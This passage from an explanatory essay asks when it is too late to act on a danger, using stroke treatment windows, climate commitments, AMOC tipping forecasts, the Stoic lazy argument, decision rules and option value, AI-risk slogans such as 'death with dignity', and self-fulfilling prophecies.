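However, in an exploratory analysis of one trial, patients with at least 26 millilitres of very severely damaged brain tissue gained no function from thrombectomy (clot removal) and had more complications, such as brain swelling. Two other trials found no benefit from thrombectomy in smaller or more distant arteries, where the clot-dissolving drug or the body more often clears the blockage anyway.

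Prabhakaran and colleagues now recommend thrombectomy up to 24 hours after a patient was last known to be well, for suitable patients with a blockage in one of the large arteries at the front of the brain, including selected people under 80 with extensive damage. They consider thrombectomy beyond 24 hours a question for research. They recommend clot-dissolving drugs within 4.5 hours and, less strongly, from 4.5 to 9 hours if a scan shows salvageable tissue. In EXTEND, one of the trials behind the weaker recommendation, 35.4% of patients on the drug had little or no disability afterwards, compared with 29.5% on placebo. However, 6.2% of patients on the drug had a symptomatic haemorrhage, compared with 0.9% on placebo.

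The clock still has one important use. Prabhakaran and colleagues tell doctors to give the drug as fast as they safely can to patients who can have it within 4.5 hours, without waiting for the more elaborate scans. Enough patients benefit at that stage without such a scan, and tissue dies during the scan. Measuring the state of something is worthwhile when the result could change the decision and getting it doesn't use up much of the remaining time.

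### How much warming is already locked in

Many people mistakenly believe that past emissions have "locked in" decades of further warming, so that nothing anyone does now will affect the climate for a generation. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues, 2020) traces this belief to a calculation featured prominently in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

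The calculation showed how much the planet would warm if the amount of carbon dioxide and other pollutants in the air stayed constant. Oceans and plants continually remove carbon dioxide from the air, so its concentration stays constant only if people keep replacing it with new emissions. Most of the supposedly inevitable warming would therefore come from future emissions.

If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, two effects would change the surface temperature in opposite directions. The ocean is still cooler than it would eventually become at today's concentrations, so it absorbs heat and slows warming at the surface. As it warmed, it would absorb less heat, which would raise the surface temperature. Meanwhile, the ocean and land would keep removing carbon dioxide from the air, which would lower the temperature.

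MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 climate models to find out which effect is larger. In the main experiment, each modelling group raised the carbon dioxide concentration until total emissions reached 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, then set emissions to zero. Fifty years later, the average temperature change across the models was −0.07 °C, with individual results from −0.36 °C to +0.29 °C. The IPCC's best estimate in its 2021 assessment was also close to zero, give or take a few tenths of a degree. On this evidence, the temperature over the next few decades depends mainly on future emissions.

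A few tenths of a degree still matter. When MacDougall and colleagues wrote, the world had warmed by about 1 °C, half a degree short of 1.5 °C, the stricter goal of the Paris climate agreement. An extra 0.1 °C would have used up a fifth of that half degree. The balance may also shift over longer periods. In an earlier simulation they describe, the planet cooled for some decades after emissions stopped and then warmed again, ending half a degree hotter after a thousand years.

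The experiment also covered only carbon dioxide, but burning fossil fuels produces particles that reflect sunlight too, and these fall out of the air quickly once the burning stops. Ending all emissions at once would therefore cause some warming at first, then gradual cooling as other greenhouse gases such as methane declined.

Existing power stations, vehicles and factories will go on emitting for years if their owners run them for their normal working lives. MacDougall and colleagues distinguish this commitment to future emissions from anything in the physics of the climate. An owner can close a coal plant early, though at a financial loss, so the window for preventing the warming from these emissions is still open.

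Sea-level rise, by contrast, continues long after the air temperature has settled, because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm and expand and ice sheets go on melting. The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimated, with low confidence, that the sea will rise by about 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5 °C, and by 19 to 22 metres if it reaches 5 °C. It is too late to keep coastlines where they are, but some 16 metres of further rise can still be avoided. A campaigner who says only that sea-level rise is "locked in" leaves out how much of it still depends on future warming.

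### Tipping points and slow recovery

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different state and does not return when the original pressure eases. The worry is that people will lose their last chance to act before they can see any change. Researchers therefore look for early warnings. The best-known one is that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches the threshold.

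A marble in a bowl shows why. In a deep bowl, a nudged marble quickly rolls back to the bottom. If the bowl gradually flattens, the marble rests in the same place but takes longer to return after each nudge. Nobody can nudge an ocean current in an experiment, but storms and unusual seasons disturb it all the time, and researchers can measure how long the effects last.

Let x be the distance from the normal state and k the rate of recovery per year. Without further disturbance, x shrinks as follows:

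x(t) = x(0) × e^(−k × t)

When the recovery rate k is 0.5 per year, a disturbance halves in 1.4 years. If k falls to 0.1, halving takes 6.9 years. In a system under constant random disturbance, the correlation between one year's value and the next is e^(−k), so it rises from 0.61 to 0.90. The variance is proportional to 1/k, so it becomes five times as large. Analysts look for both increases in long records.

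*Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes an apparent success. Using sediment from the floor of the tropical Pacific, researchers found that recovery slowed before the Earth switched from a warm "greenhouse" climate to one with ice sheets, about 34 million years ago. But they already knew that the switch had happened. To learn how often the signal is a false alarm, someone would also have to examine periods in which recovery slowed and nothing followed. Under Bayes' rule, the rate of false alarms largely determines how far a warning can be trusted.

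The most disputed forecast of this kind concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north at the surface and returns cold water south at depth. If it collapsed, northern Europe would become much colder. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that it would collapse around the middle of this century if emissions continued on their current course, with a 95% confidence range from 2025 to 2095. Direct measurements go back only to 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea-surface temperatures in the northern Atlantic since 1870 as a stand-in.

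Estimating a tipping date from slowing recovery requires an assumption about what kind of threshold lies ahead. The assumption here is a saddle-node bifurcation, at which the system's stable state disappears. If conditions move towards it at a steady pace, the square of the recovery rate, k, falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the tipping point. An analyst can fit a line to past values of k² and extend it to zero to estimate the date.

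Small errors in k can change the result by decades or more. Suppose k has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 over 50 years. Its square has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16, and at that rate it will reach zero, the threshold, in another 89 years. But if k today is really 0.35, the threshold is only 48 years away, and if it is 0.45, 213 years away. The analyst has to measure k very precisely from a noisy record to predict even the century of the collapse.

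In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024), Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same kind of extrapolation to the AMOC with different temperature records and different stand-ins for the circulation, and got tipping dates from 2050 to 8065. They also objected that the assumptions behind the extrapolation might be wrong, and that filling gaps in old ship records can affect the statistics researchers are looking for.

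Ben-Yami and colleagues' result is strong evidence against trusting the Ditlevsens' dates, but it doesn't show that the circulation is safe. Their range starts in 2050, so a collapse could still come within the lifetime of most people now alive.

Newer work gives some support to the underlying worry but leaves the date open. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports signs of slowing recovery in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic, in observations and in climate models. The observed signal matched the modelled one only when the models had warmed beyond the Paris goal. If that result holds, the models overstate the circulation's stability, and it could tip much earlier than they indicate.

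van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023), in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, simulated a collapse by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic in a detailed climate model. Because they knew when the simulated collapse occurred, they could test the usual statistical warnings, and found that the results depended on which stretch of time they analysed. They proposed tracking how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, which reached a minimum before the collapse. This is closer to what a stroke doctor does with a scan, since the movement of fresh water is part of what keeps the circulation going or shuts it down. So far, though, they have shown that the signal works in a simulation, whereas stroke doctors have tested theirs on patients.

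A system can also change state without its recovery slowing first. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) points out that a random shock can push a system into another state while the threshold is still some way off, and that a change in conditions can do the same without crossing such a threshold. It also questions whether all the collapses in simulations are permanent, since some might be long but temporary.

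*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which ecosystems rarely showed a detectable threshold. Many ecosystems may adapt and change gradually, in which case there is often no single moment when it becomes too late to protect them. But long, reliable records are scarce, so some thresholds may have gone unnoticed.

### Questions that separate closed from costly

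These cases suggest five questions to ask of anyone who says that a window has closed. Each of them can mislead.

- **What does the remedy need in order to work, and has anyone checked that it is still there?** A stroke doctor looks for living tissue, but people judging advanced AI have no agreed equivalent. Even a good measurement can be mistaken for more than it is, as when doctors took every part of a scan's "core" for dead.

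- **Where did the deadline come from?** A deadline is strong evidence if people tried the remedy after it and failed, and weak evidence if it is only the longest delay anyone has tested. But an untested remedy may fail too. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe trials of another clot-dissolving drug, desmoteplase, in which doctors gave it 3 to 9 hours after a stroke to patients who still had living penumbra. It did not make them more likely to regain their independence.

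- **What does the forecast assume that people will go on doing?** The warming "in the pipeline" turned out to consist mostly of future emissions. Someone can make the opposite mistake by assuming a change that nobody can carry out, such as ending all emissions tomorrow, and concluding that there is plenty of time.

- **Would more money, staff or political effort change the answer?** If so, the window is costly rather than closed, at least for anyone who can get those resources. In 25 Colombian hospitals between 2017 and 2021, Solarte Ordoñez and colleagues report, only 3.0% of 7,963 stroke patients received thrombectomy. Many of the others would not have been suitable for it, but for a suitable patient in a town with no specialist, the window closes while the tissue is still alive. A health ministry could reopen it for next year's patients by paying for equipment and training, which does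 nothing for this one.

- **How uncertain is the date, and what has the forecaster taken for granted?** A range from 2050 to 8065 supports neither despair nor delay. A narrow range may look more informative only because it leaves out the largest doubts. The Ditlevsens' range of 70 years measured the uncertainty within their chosen model and temperature record, and most of the disagreement was about whether to choose them.

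## What to do if the window is probably closed

Someone who has asked these questions about a claim that a window has closed will usually end up with a probability. A surgeon may think it 90% likely that a tumour has spread too far to remove, and a diplomat may give a treaty one chance in twenty. Stopping may be right in such cases, but that also depends on what success would be worth, what resources the effort would take and what else the same people could be doing. People often decide to stop on the probability alone.

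Fatalists' argument for stopping doesn't depend on probabilities. They hold that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does, so effort is pointless even while the window is open. Few people would call themselves fatalists, but many reason like fatalists when they say that either we will get through this or we won't.

### The lazy argument

Ancient philosophers called this the idle or lazy argument. Cicero set it out in *On Fate*, which The Logic Museum publishes in Latin and English. It is addressed to someone who is ill:

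1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. Therefore, there is no point in calling a doctor.

Opponents used the argument against the Stoics, who believed that fate governs everything. But Cicero noticed that it works just as well without fate. If the first premise says "it has always been true that you will recover" and the second is changed to match, the argument is a problem for anyone who thinks there is a fact about how things will turn out.

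Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, replied that some events are fated only together with the acts that cause them. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he is also fated to have an opponent. A patient's recovery may likewise be fated along with the call to the doctor, in which case the first premise is false.

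*Is Diogenianus … a Source for Chrysippus’ Reply to the Idle Argument?* (Ferreira, 2012) discusses another of Chrysippus's examples, in which someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave the ring without taking a punch. Hegesarchus would be foolish to fight with his arms down because of the prediction, since it depends on his guarding himself well. A health minister who cuts the vaccination budget because forecasters expect no epidemic makes the same mistake.

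Chrysippus also allowed that some events are "simple", meaning that they will happen whatever the person does. His example, in Cicero's version, is that Socrates will die on a certain day. Ferreira describes how two modern scholars disagree about this example. David Sedley takes it at face value, so that even if Socrates had escaped from prison, he would still have died that day, perhaps from an illness. Susanne Bobzien objects that this reading gives the lazy patient a new excuse, because anyone who is ill can wonder whether their death from that illness is a simple event.

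To claim that a window has closed is to claim that certain actors, using certain means, can no longer prevent a disaster. Some of these claims are true, even though actions generally have effects. But supporting one takes evidence about the particular case, such as a scan or a fuel gauge reading, and not just the fact that the future will turn out one way or another.

Tad Brennan, a modern scholar of Stoicism, thinks Chrysippus's reply fails because people almost never know that an act is necessary for a result. The patient might recover without the doctor, or might call the doctor tomorrow instead. In the lecture notes *Brennan Chapter 16*, Bailly answers that people can act on what is most likely to work. Some patients die because they went to a doctor, but more are cured. Bailly's answer seems right, and it replaces a question about fate with one about probabilities.

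### Why the reasoning fails

The lazy patient relies on dominance, the decision-theory rule that if one option is better in every possible case, it is the one to choose. Suppose recovery is worth 100, death is worth 0, and the money and trouble of calling the doctor reduce either value by 1.

| | You recover | You die |
|---|---|---|
| Call the doctor | 99 | −1 |
| Don't call | 100 | 0 |

Calling the doctor affects which column the patient ends up in, so it can be the better choice even though not calling scores 1 higher in both columns. If 80% of patients recover with a doctor and 30% without one, calling is worth 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × (−1) = 79, and not calling is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the choice doesn't affect which column applies.

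The remedy is to choose columns that the act can't change. Bledin does this in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals* for someone in wartime London who hears an air-raid siren during supper. A large bomb would kill this person anywhere, but a small one would kill them only if they stayed at the table. Each of the three cases below has a probability of one in three. Life counts as 100, death as −100, and the trouble of taking shelter as −1.

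| | Large bomb | Small bomb | No bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shelter | −101 | 99 | 99 |
| Stay at the table | −100 | −100 | 100 |

Staying is better by only 1 in two of the three columns, while sheltering is better by 199 in the middle column. On average, sheltering is worth about 32 and staying about −33. Sheltering is better as long as the chance of a small bomb is above 1 in 200.

Philosophers agree that the lazy argument fails but disagree about which step is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on fatalism, calls Chrysippus's reply "exactly right" but finds it unclear which step is wrong in the version that leaves out fate. Bledin thinks the mistake is in the last step. On one reading, it is true that you are better off staying if you are going to die, and also if you are going to live, but it doesn't follow that you are better off staying.

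Bledin's comparison is a puzzle about a missing cat. Rose has two orange cats and one grey, Pearl has two grey and one orange, and one of the six has gone missing. If the missing cat is Rose's, it is probably orange, and if it is Pearl's, it is probably grey. Either way, one colour is more likely than the other. But three of the six cats are orange and three are grey, so for someone who doesn't know whose cat is missing, the colours are equally likely. A judgment can therefore hold under each of two suppositions and still fail for someone who doesn't know which is true, and judgments about what someone had better do are of this kind.

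### Dancing after the hunt

In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), the British philosopher Michael Dummett finds a different fault in the fatalist's argument. He recalls that the air-raid version was popular in London during the bombing, when people said that a bomb either had your number on it or didn't. He lets the fatalist use a weak sense of "if", in which any "if" statement counts as true when its condition is never met. In this sense, a person who takes shelter and survives can truly say "if I don't take shelter, I will survive", but can also truly say "if I don't take shelter, I will die". The first statement therefore can't prove that the shelter made no difference.

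Dummett then applied this reasoning to the past. He imagined a tribe whose young men spend two days travelling to a lion hunt, two days hunting and two days coming home. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave. On the fifth day someone tells him to stop, because the young men have already been brave or cowardly. Dummett argued that the chief can answer, just as the Londoner answers the fatalist, that they may have been brave because he was going to keep dancing.

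He admitted that this reply "sounds sophistical", and it could be taken as an objection to his whole diagnosis, since an answer to fatalism seems too generous if it defends the late dancing as well as it defends the shelter. *Fatalism*, a set of university course notes, uses a stronger sense of "if", which concerns what would happen in the situation most like the real one except that the person acts differently. In this sense the shelter matters, because a small bomb would kill the Londoner if he stayed at the table, but the late dancing makes no difference, because the hunt would have gone the same way if the chief had sat down on the fifth day. The notes also distinguish changing the future, which nobody can do, from affecting it, which people do whenever their acts help to cause what happens.

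A safety window may have closed even if nobody knows it has. People therefore have to decide under uncertainty, and some will keep working after the chance has gone, like a campaigner who keeps knocking on doors after the polls have shut because nobody has counted the votes.

Dummett also distinguished between predicting an event from its causes and knowing that it will happen because we intend it. Someone who predicts from causes that a project will certainly fail can't consistently think that any act in their power would save it. But someone who knows it will fail only because they have decided to leave can still change their mind. Anyone on a small team who predicts that it will fail should check whether they are assuming that they will quit.

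### Whether despair is a mistake

Unlike fatalists, people who despair usually accept that acts have effects but think their own will have none that matter. In *Climate Change: Against Despair*, McKinnon (2014) examines this reasoning in people who see no point in cutting their own emissions. She defines despair as losing hope after judging a goal impossible or extremely unlikely. In her view, giving up is often the right response to such a judgment, and is tragic only when the goal was worth having and the judgment was wrong.

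McKinnon thinks the judgment "whatever I do will make no difference" is wrong. If turning up one thermostat contributes nothing to climate change, neither does any other single act, and humans can't have caused it. Since they did, some individual acts must contribute.

McKinnon uses an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan to answer a more careful pessimist, who might say that each act contributes a little, but too little for anyone to notice. A victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current by an imperceptible amount. The victim feels nothing when all the switches are off and is in agony when they are all on. As the switches are turned on one by one, the victim's answer to "are you in pain?" must change at some point, so at least one switch makes a noticeable difference.

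Suppose that the victim notices the pain increase in ten equal steps. A person who flips one switch without knowing where the steps are has a 1% chance of causing a tenth of the pain. On average, they cause a thousandth of the total, the same as if everyone had caused an equal share.

The argument shows only that the effect is not zero. Whether avoiding it is worth the trouble depends on how large the share is and how much effort avoiding it takes. McKinnon also groups extremely unlikely goals with impossible ones, which makes giving up look right too often. A person should put no effort into an impossible goal, but a 2% chance of saving a city is worth a good deal of work.

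Nguyen's *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown* argues that an emotion is apt if it fits the facts, as anger fits an injustice. Despair fits a situation that people lack the power to change, and Nguyen thinks the climate crisis is one because power over it is so fragmented. On this view, despair may be accurate even if it is not useful, and telling young activists to cheer up can do them an injustice.

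Nguyen also describes a puzzle in which two people want equally badly to keep warming below 2 °C and agree on the odds, yet one hopes and the other despairs. If they also have the same skills and alternatives, they have the same reasons to act despite feeling differently. So even if Nguyen is right that despair fits the facts, the person who despairs may still have good reason to work toward the goal.

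### The decision rule

The air-raid calculation works for any window that may have closed. Let p be the probability that the effort will make the difference, B the benefit if it does, c the cost, and A the net value of the best other use of the same time and money. The effort is worthwhile if it beats both doing nothing and the alternative:

p × B − c > 0 and p × B − c > A

If the effort has a 5% chance of producing a benefit of 50 and uses resources worth 1, its expected value is 0.05 × 50 − 1 = 1.5. That is better than doing nothing but worse than an alternative with an expected value of 3.

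The probability of success, p, is the chance that the window is open multiplied by the chance that the effort works if it is. If the effort would work half the time with the window open, a 5% chance of success means the window is 90% likely to be closed. The table uses the same benefit and cost.

| Probability that the window is closed | Chance that the effort works | Net value | Against doing nothing | Against an alternative worth 3 |
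|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 11.5 | Better | Better |
| 80% | 10% | 4 | Better | Better |
| 90% | 5% | 1.5 | Better | Worse |
| 98% | 1% | −0.5 | Worse | Worse |

Here it makes sense to switch to the alternative once the window is more than 84% likely to have closed, and to stop even without an alternative once that probability exceeds 96%. It would therefore be a mistake to stop at 80% because the window is "probably closed", and continuing at 90% because "there's still a chance" may mean missing a better option.

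A and c differ from person to person. A specialist in arms treaties may have no other work worth 3, while a general engineer may have plenty, so two colleagues who agree on every probability can reasonably make different choices. The value of the alternative also falls as people move to it. If ten engineers are enough to do the other job well, an eleventh may add only 1 there and should stay in their current work. The rule therefore works best for decisions about the next person or the next month of work, and it rarely means that a whole field should leave at once. The rule also treats p as fixed, though one person's effort can change the odds by changing what other people do.

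### Moving from prevention to protection

When prevention is less likely to succeed, harm is more likely, so protection against it is more valuable. Suppose a coastal town can build a wall that costs 2 and would prevent 10 in flood damage. If the flood is 30% likely, the wall's expected net benefit is 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. If the flood is 90% likely, the net benefit is 7. So if a councillor says it is too late to stop the flood, that is a strong reason to build the wall rather than do nothing.

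Switching from prevention to protection makes sense when protection would still leave something worth having, there is time to put it in place, and the people concerned can do the work. Protection can have a safety window too. If a wall takes ten years to build, a town has to start at least ten years before it needs the wall, and it could miss that deadline by spending the time on a last attempt at prevention.

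Nobody can adapt to human extinction the way a coastal town can adapt to flooding by moving inland. In that case A is small, and it may be worth trying to prevent the disaster even when the chance of success would be too low to justify trying to prevent a flood. If many people would survive the feared catastrophe, prevention has to be weighed against storing food and planning for recovery.

Often only the best outcome is lost, and people can still work both to limit the harm and to prepare for it. Coastal towns, for example, need protection from the sea-level rise that is already unavoidable, and lower emissions to limit any further rise. According to Nguyen, the political theorist Jakob Huber thinks that temporary despair can help by breaking a fixation on the lost outcome. Someone who has hoped for years to keep warming below 1.5 °C may need to lose that hope before paying attention to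 the people whom greater warming already harms.

### Giving up in a way that can be undone

The decision rule assumes that people choose once. In practice they often learn more later, and an irreversible choice prevents them from using what they learn. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point in 1974 about developing wild land, and Claude Henry made it independently the same year about irreversible investments. They showed that a planner who compares only average costs and benefits will make irreversible choices too readily. Keeping a choice open has its own value, which economists call option value.

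Take the window that is 90% likely to be closed, with an alternative worth 3. Suppose that a reliable test next year will reveal whether it is open. A team that disbands for good today gets 3. A team that waits for the test has a 10% chance of finding the window open, and the effort would then be worth 0.5 × 50 − 1 = 24. Otherwise it takes the alternative:

0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.1

The option to return is worth 5.1 − 3 = 2.1, so the team should sacrifice up to that much to keep it, even though the team should leave if forced to choose today.

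The option's value depends on the quality of the news. If the test is right only 80% of the time, whether the window is open or closed, the option is worth just under 1. If no news is coming that could change the decision, the option is worth nothing.

People can accept that a window is probably closed without giving up irrevocably. They can move most of the staff to other work, keep two or three who know how the old project ran, store the data and leave the permits in force. They would need much stronger evidence to justify destroying the equipment or dissolving the only organisation that could restart the work.

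Option value does not always favour waiting. The example assumes that the window, if open, will stay open until the test arrives. If it is closing, the team may lose the chance it meant to preserve by waiting a year, and acting before the test may be better. Carrying on can be irreversible too, because the team cannot recover the money or years it spends.

A team also risks renewing the option forever, because new results could always arrive next year. It can guard against this by writing down in advance which result would make it return, when it expects that result, and what it will do if the result doesn't arrive by then.

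### Death with dignity and playing to your outs

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to keep working when success seems almost impossible. He thought that humanity would very probably fail to align advanced AI and that the failure would kill everyone. When doubling the chance of survival takes it "from 0% to 0%", as he put it, people find it hard to stay motivated. He suggested that they aim instead to help humanity "die with dignity", and measured dignity by the log-odds of survival:

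log₂(p / (1 − p))

Measured in bits of log odds, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to about 67%. On this scale, people in a desperate position can see that their work matters.

Using log-odds instead of probability doesn't change how one person ranks plans, because whatever raises one raises the other. The choice of scale does matter when someone decides how hard to work, because a bit gained near 50% adds 17 percentage points to the chance of survival, while a bit gained near 0.1% adds a tenth of a point. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that he had fought hardest when the chance seemed to be around a half and was now trying a little less hard. Someone who counts only bits would miss this difference and couldn't compare the work with an alternative.

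Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agreed with the strategy but disliked the name, which made him think of terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. His replacement comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind works out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plays as if one of them will come. If two of the 40 cards left are outs and one draw remains, the player will lose 95% of the time, but still does better to play for an out because losing by less is worth nothing.

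Ladish thought that "playing to your outs" in AI work would mostly mean looking for outs, such as research ideas that might work or policies that would buy time. He was confident that the phrase helped him but much less sure that it would help others.

Several commenters on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that card players know their deck, while people facing a real danger don't know all their outs and may be wrong about some of the ones they see. Suppose a player gives up a sound position to bet on a card that comes 5% of the time, when the opponent would have blundered 8% of the time. The player has lowered the chance of winning while believing there was no other way. One commenter concluded that people should hardly ever play to their outs and should try to learn more about the game instead.

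Ladish replied that finding outs is hard under either slogan, and that people who have no route to victory will probably lose. The objection still seems right about choosing between plans. A research programme that would help in many possible futures is usually a better choice than one that needs a particular lucky event, unless there is good evidence that nothing else can work. The card player's advice also fits badly where partial success has value, because in a card game a narrow loss is no better than a heavy one. A country that fails to stop an epidemic still gains a great deal by halving it.

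### Desperate gambles

Both slogans are meant for people who think they are about to lose everything, and such people may conclude they have nothing left to lose. In the gravest cases, governments have started preventive wars because they thought waiting would weaken their position.

Psychologists have found that the prospect of loss makes gambles more attractive. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses more on average (3,200), but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000, though the gamble was then better on average. These were hypothetical questions about money, so the answers can't show how a government or a research group would behave. But they do suggest that someone who regards disaster as nearly certain will find a long shot more appealing than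 they should.

A campaigner who acts only on the most likely case can make the wrong choice even when right about that case. Suppose a drastic plan has a 4% chance of preventing a catastrophe but would wreck everyone else's efforts. A campaigner who thinks those efforts have a 1% chance of success will favour the plan. But suppose the campaigner is only 80% sure of this, and sees a 20% chance that the other efforts are much better than they look and would succeed a quarter of the time. The overall chance that those efforts succeed is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.8%, so the plan makes the catastrophe more likely.

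Yudkowsky warned against the related habit of assuming that a discouraging fact is false because we are doomed if it is true. Each such assumption makes a plan less relevant to the real world. Three independent assumptions with a 20% chance each are all true less than 1% of the time. He also refused to break ordinary moral rules for a plan that would probably fail. Expected value supports this refusal, because the harm from such a plan is often certain, while the benefit that is supposed to excuse it is very unlikely.

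The log-odds measure itself gives less protection than his warnings do. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. A safe plan would raise it to 2%. A gamble has a 10% chance of raising it to 30% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0.5%, which makes 3.45% overall. Averaging the log-odds of the gamble's two outcomes favors the safe plan, which gains about one bit while the gamble loses about 0.4 bits on average. But if the aim is survival and the numbers are sound, the gamble is the right choice because its overall chance of survival is higher. The best reason to refuse most real gambles of this kind is that the numbers are not sound, since the person proposing the plan usually made them up and wants it to work.

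Ladish also rejected "crazy or violent" plans, arguing that most are foolish and unlikely to succeed. A commenter replied that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a slogan could inspire many good plans and still do harm on balance. Ladish agreed that the worry was legitimate but said that people drawn to rash plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. This example is only slightly reassuring, because the cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

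The danger grows with the number of people acting. Another commenter imagined a hundred people who each play to their own outs and work at cross-purposes. If each has a 2% chance of mistaking a harmful plan for the only way out and acting on it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. So a group made up almost entirely of sensible people can still be likely to produce a reckless act, unless its members have to persuade one another first.

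Nobody seems to have tested whether either slogan makes people more reckless. An experiment by the economist Alex Imas, published in 2016, gives a slight reason to prefer Yudkowsky's. People who were losing took more risk while the loss was only on paper, and less after they had handed over the money. Someone who has accepted a defeat may be less tempted to try to win everything back at once than someone still playing to win. But the participants lost small sums, and a person who has accepted the end of the world may react differently.

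Before acting on a drastic plan, people can repeat their calculation using the chance that a well-informed colleague who disagrees with them would give of the window still being open. If the plan looks good only with their own estimate, they are risking other people's remaining chances on the assumption that their own pessimism is correct.

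## How believing it is too late can make it true

The decision rule takes the chance of success as given, but when an effort needs many people, that chance depends partly on how many of them expect it to succeed. If enough of them decide it is too late and stay away, the effort fails and they appear to have been right.

The American sociologist Robert Merton named this mechanism in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He used the term for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his main example, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank can't pay its depositors, they all rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make the bank fail. Merton noted that anyone who believed the rumour can then point to the failure as proof.

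### An effort that needs forty groups

Suppose a safety measure will work if at least 40 of 100 groups take part. Each group that takes part gives up 3 units of value and gains 10 if the measure works. A group that puts the probability of success at p expects a net gain of 10 × p − 3, so it joins only if p is at least 30%.

| Belief that all 100 groups share | Expected gain from joining | Groups that join | Result |
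|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1 | 0 | Failure; nobody gains or loses |
| 50% | 2 | 100 | Success; each group gains 7 |

The groups, the costs and the measure are the same in both rows. Neither belief was accurate, because the effort was certain to fail if every group put its chances at 20% and certain to succeed if every group put them at 50%. But the groups see only the result, and either result makes them more confident in what they already believed. A pessimistic group that changes its mind can't rescue the effort alone, and if it tried, it would pay 3 and get nothing. Even if all 100 groups know they would be better off if everyone joined, they may still stay out because each expects the others to.

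Real groups disagree about the odds, and when they do, a few of them can decide the outcome. If 45 groups put the chance at 50% and 55 put it at 20%, the 45 join and the effort succeeds. If a discouraging rumour then leads six of the hopeful groups to lower their estimate to 20%, only 39 join, the effort fails, and they lose a total of 117. Those 39 groups judged the measure correctly but expected more groups to join.

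The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig analyzed the same problem in banks in 1983. A bank lets depositors withdraw at any time but lends their money for years, and it loses money if it must sell the loans early. In a simplified version with invented figures, 100 people deposit 100 each. The loans return 120 for every 100 if the bank holds them to the end, but only 70 if it sells them today. If 10 people withdraw today, the bank can pay them and still give the others about 114 each later. If all 100 withdraw today, the bank raises only 7,000 and the last 30 people in the queue get nothing. Waiting pays better as long as fewer than 28 people withdraw, so each depositor has to guess what the rest will do.

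Diamond and Dybvig showed that a government guarantee can stop such a run without costing anything, because people who are sure of their money have no reason to hurry. A sponsor could do the same for the 100 groups by promising to refund each group's 3 if the effort fails. The groups would then have nothing to lose, so all would join and the sponsor would pay nothing. But if the measure can't work however many groups take part, the sponsor would have to pay 300.

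### When pessimism is not the cause

Pessimism can only fulfil itself if people's actions affect the outcome. Merton pointed out that predictions about Halley's comet don't change its orbit. A run can ruin a sound bank, but a bank whose loans are already worthless will fail anyway, and the run only affects which depositors lose their money.

The model can include this by letting q be the probability that the measure works if at least 40 groups take part. The example above assumed that q was 100%. If q is 60%, a group that trusts the others to join expects to gain 10 × 0.6 − 3 = 3, and a group that doesn't trust them stays out, so hope and pessimism can both still be self-fulfilling. If q is 20%, a group expects to lose 1 even when all the others are certain to join. The groups are then right to stay out, and if someone talked them all into joining, their combined expected loss would be 100.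 Pessimism also stops being self-fulfilling if one group can succeed alone, because a single group that disagrees can prove the others wrong.

People who answer every claim that the window has closed with "you will make it come true" overlook the possibility that q is low. A conditional pledge, in which each group promises to take part only if at least 39 others do, can help show whether pessimists doubt the remedy or one another. Nobody who signs risks having to act alone, so groups that only doubted each other should sign. If few sign, the rest probably doubt the remedy itself or don't trust each other to keep the promise.

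### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A prediction can also make itself false. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", and most people who issue a warning hope for one. In the model, a credible warning of disaster might raise the benefit that groups see in joining from 10 to 20. A group that puts the chance of success at 20% then expects to gain 20 × 0.2 − 3 = 1, so it joins, the effort succeeds and the disaster never happens.

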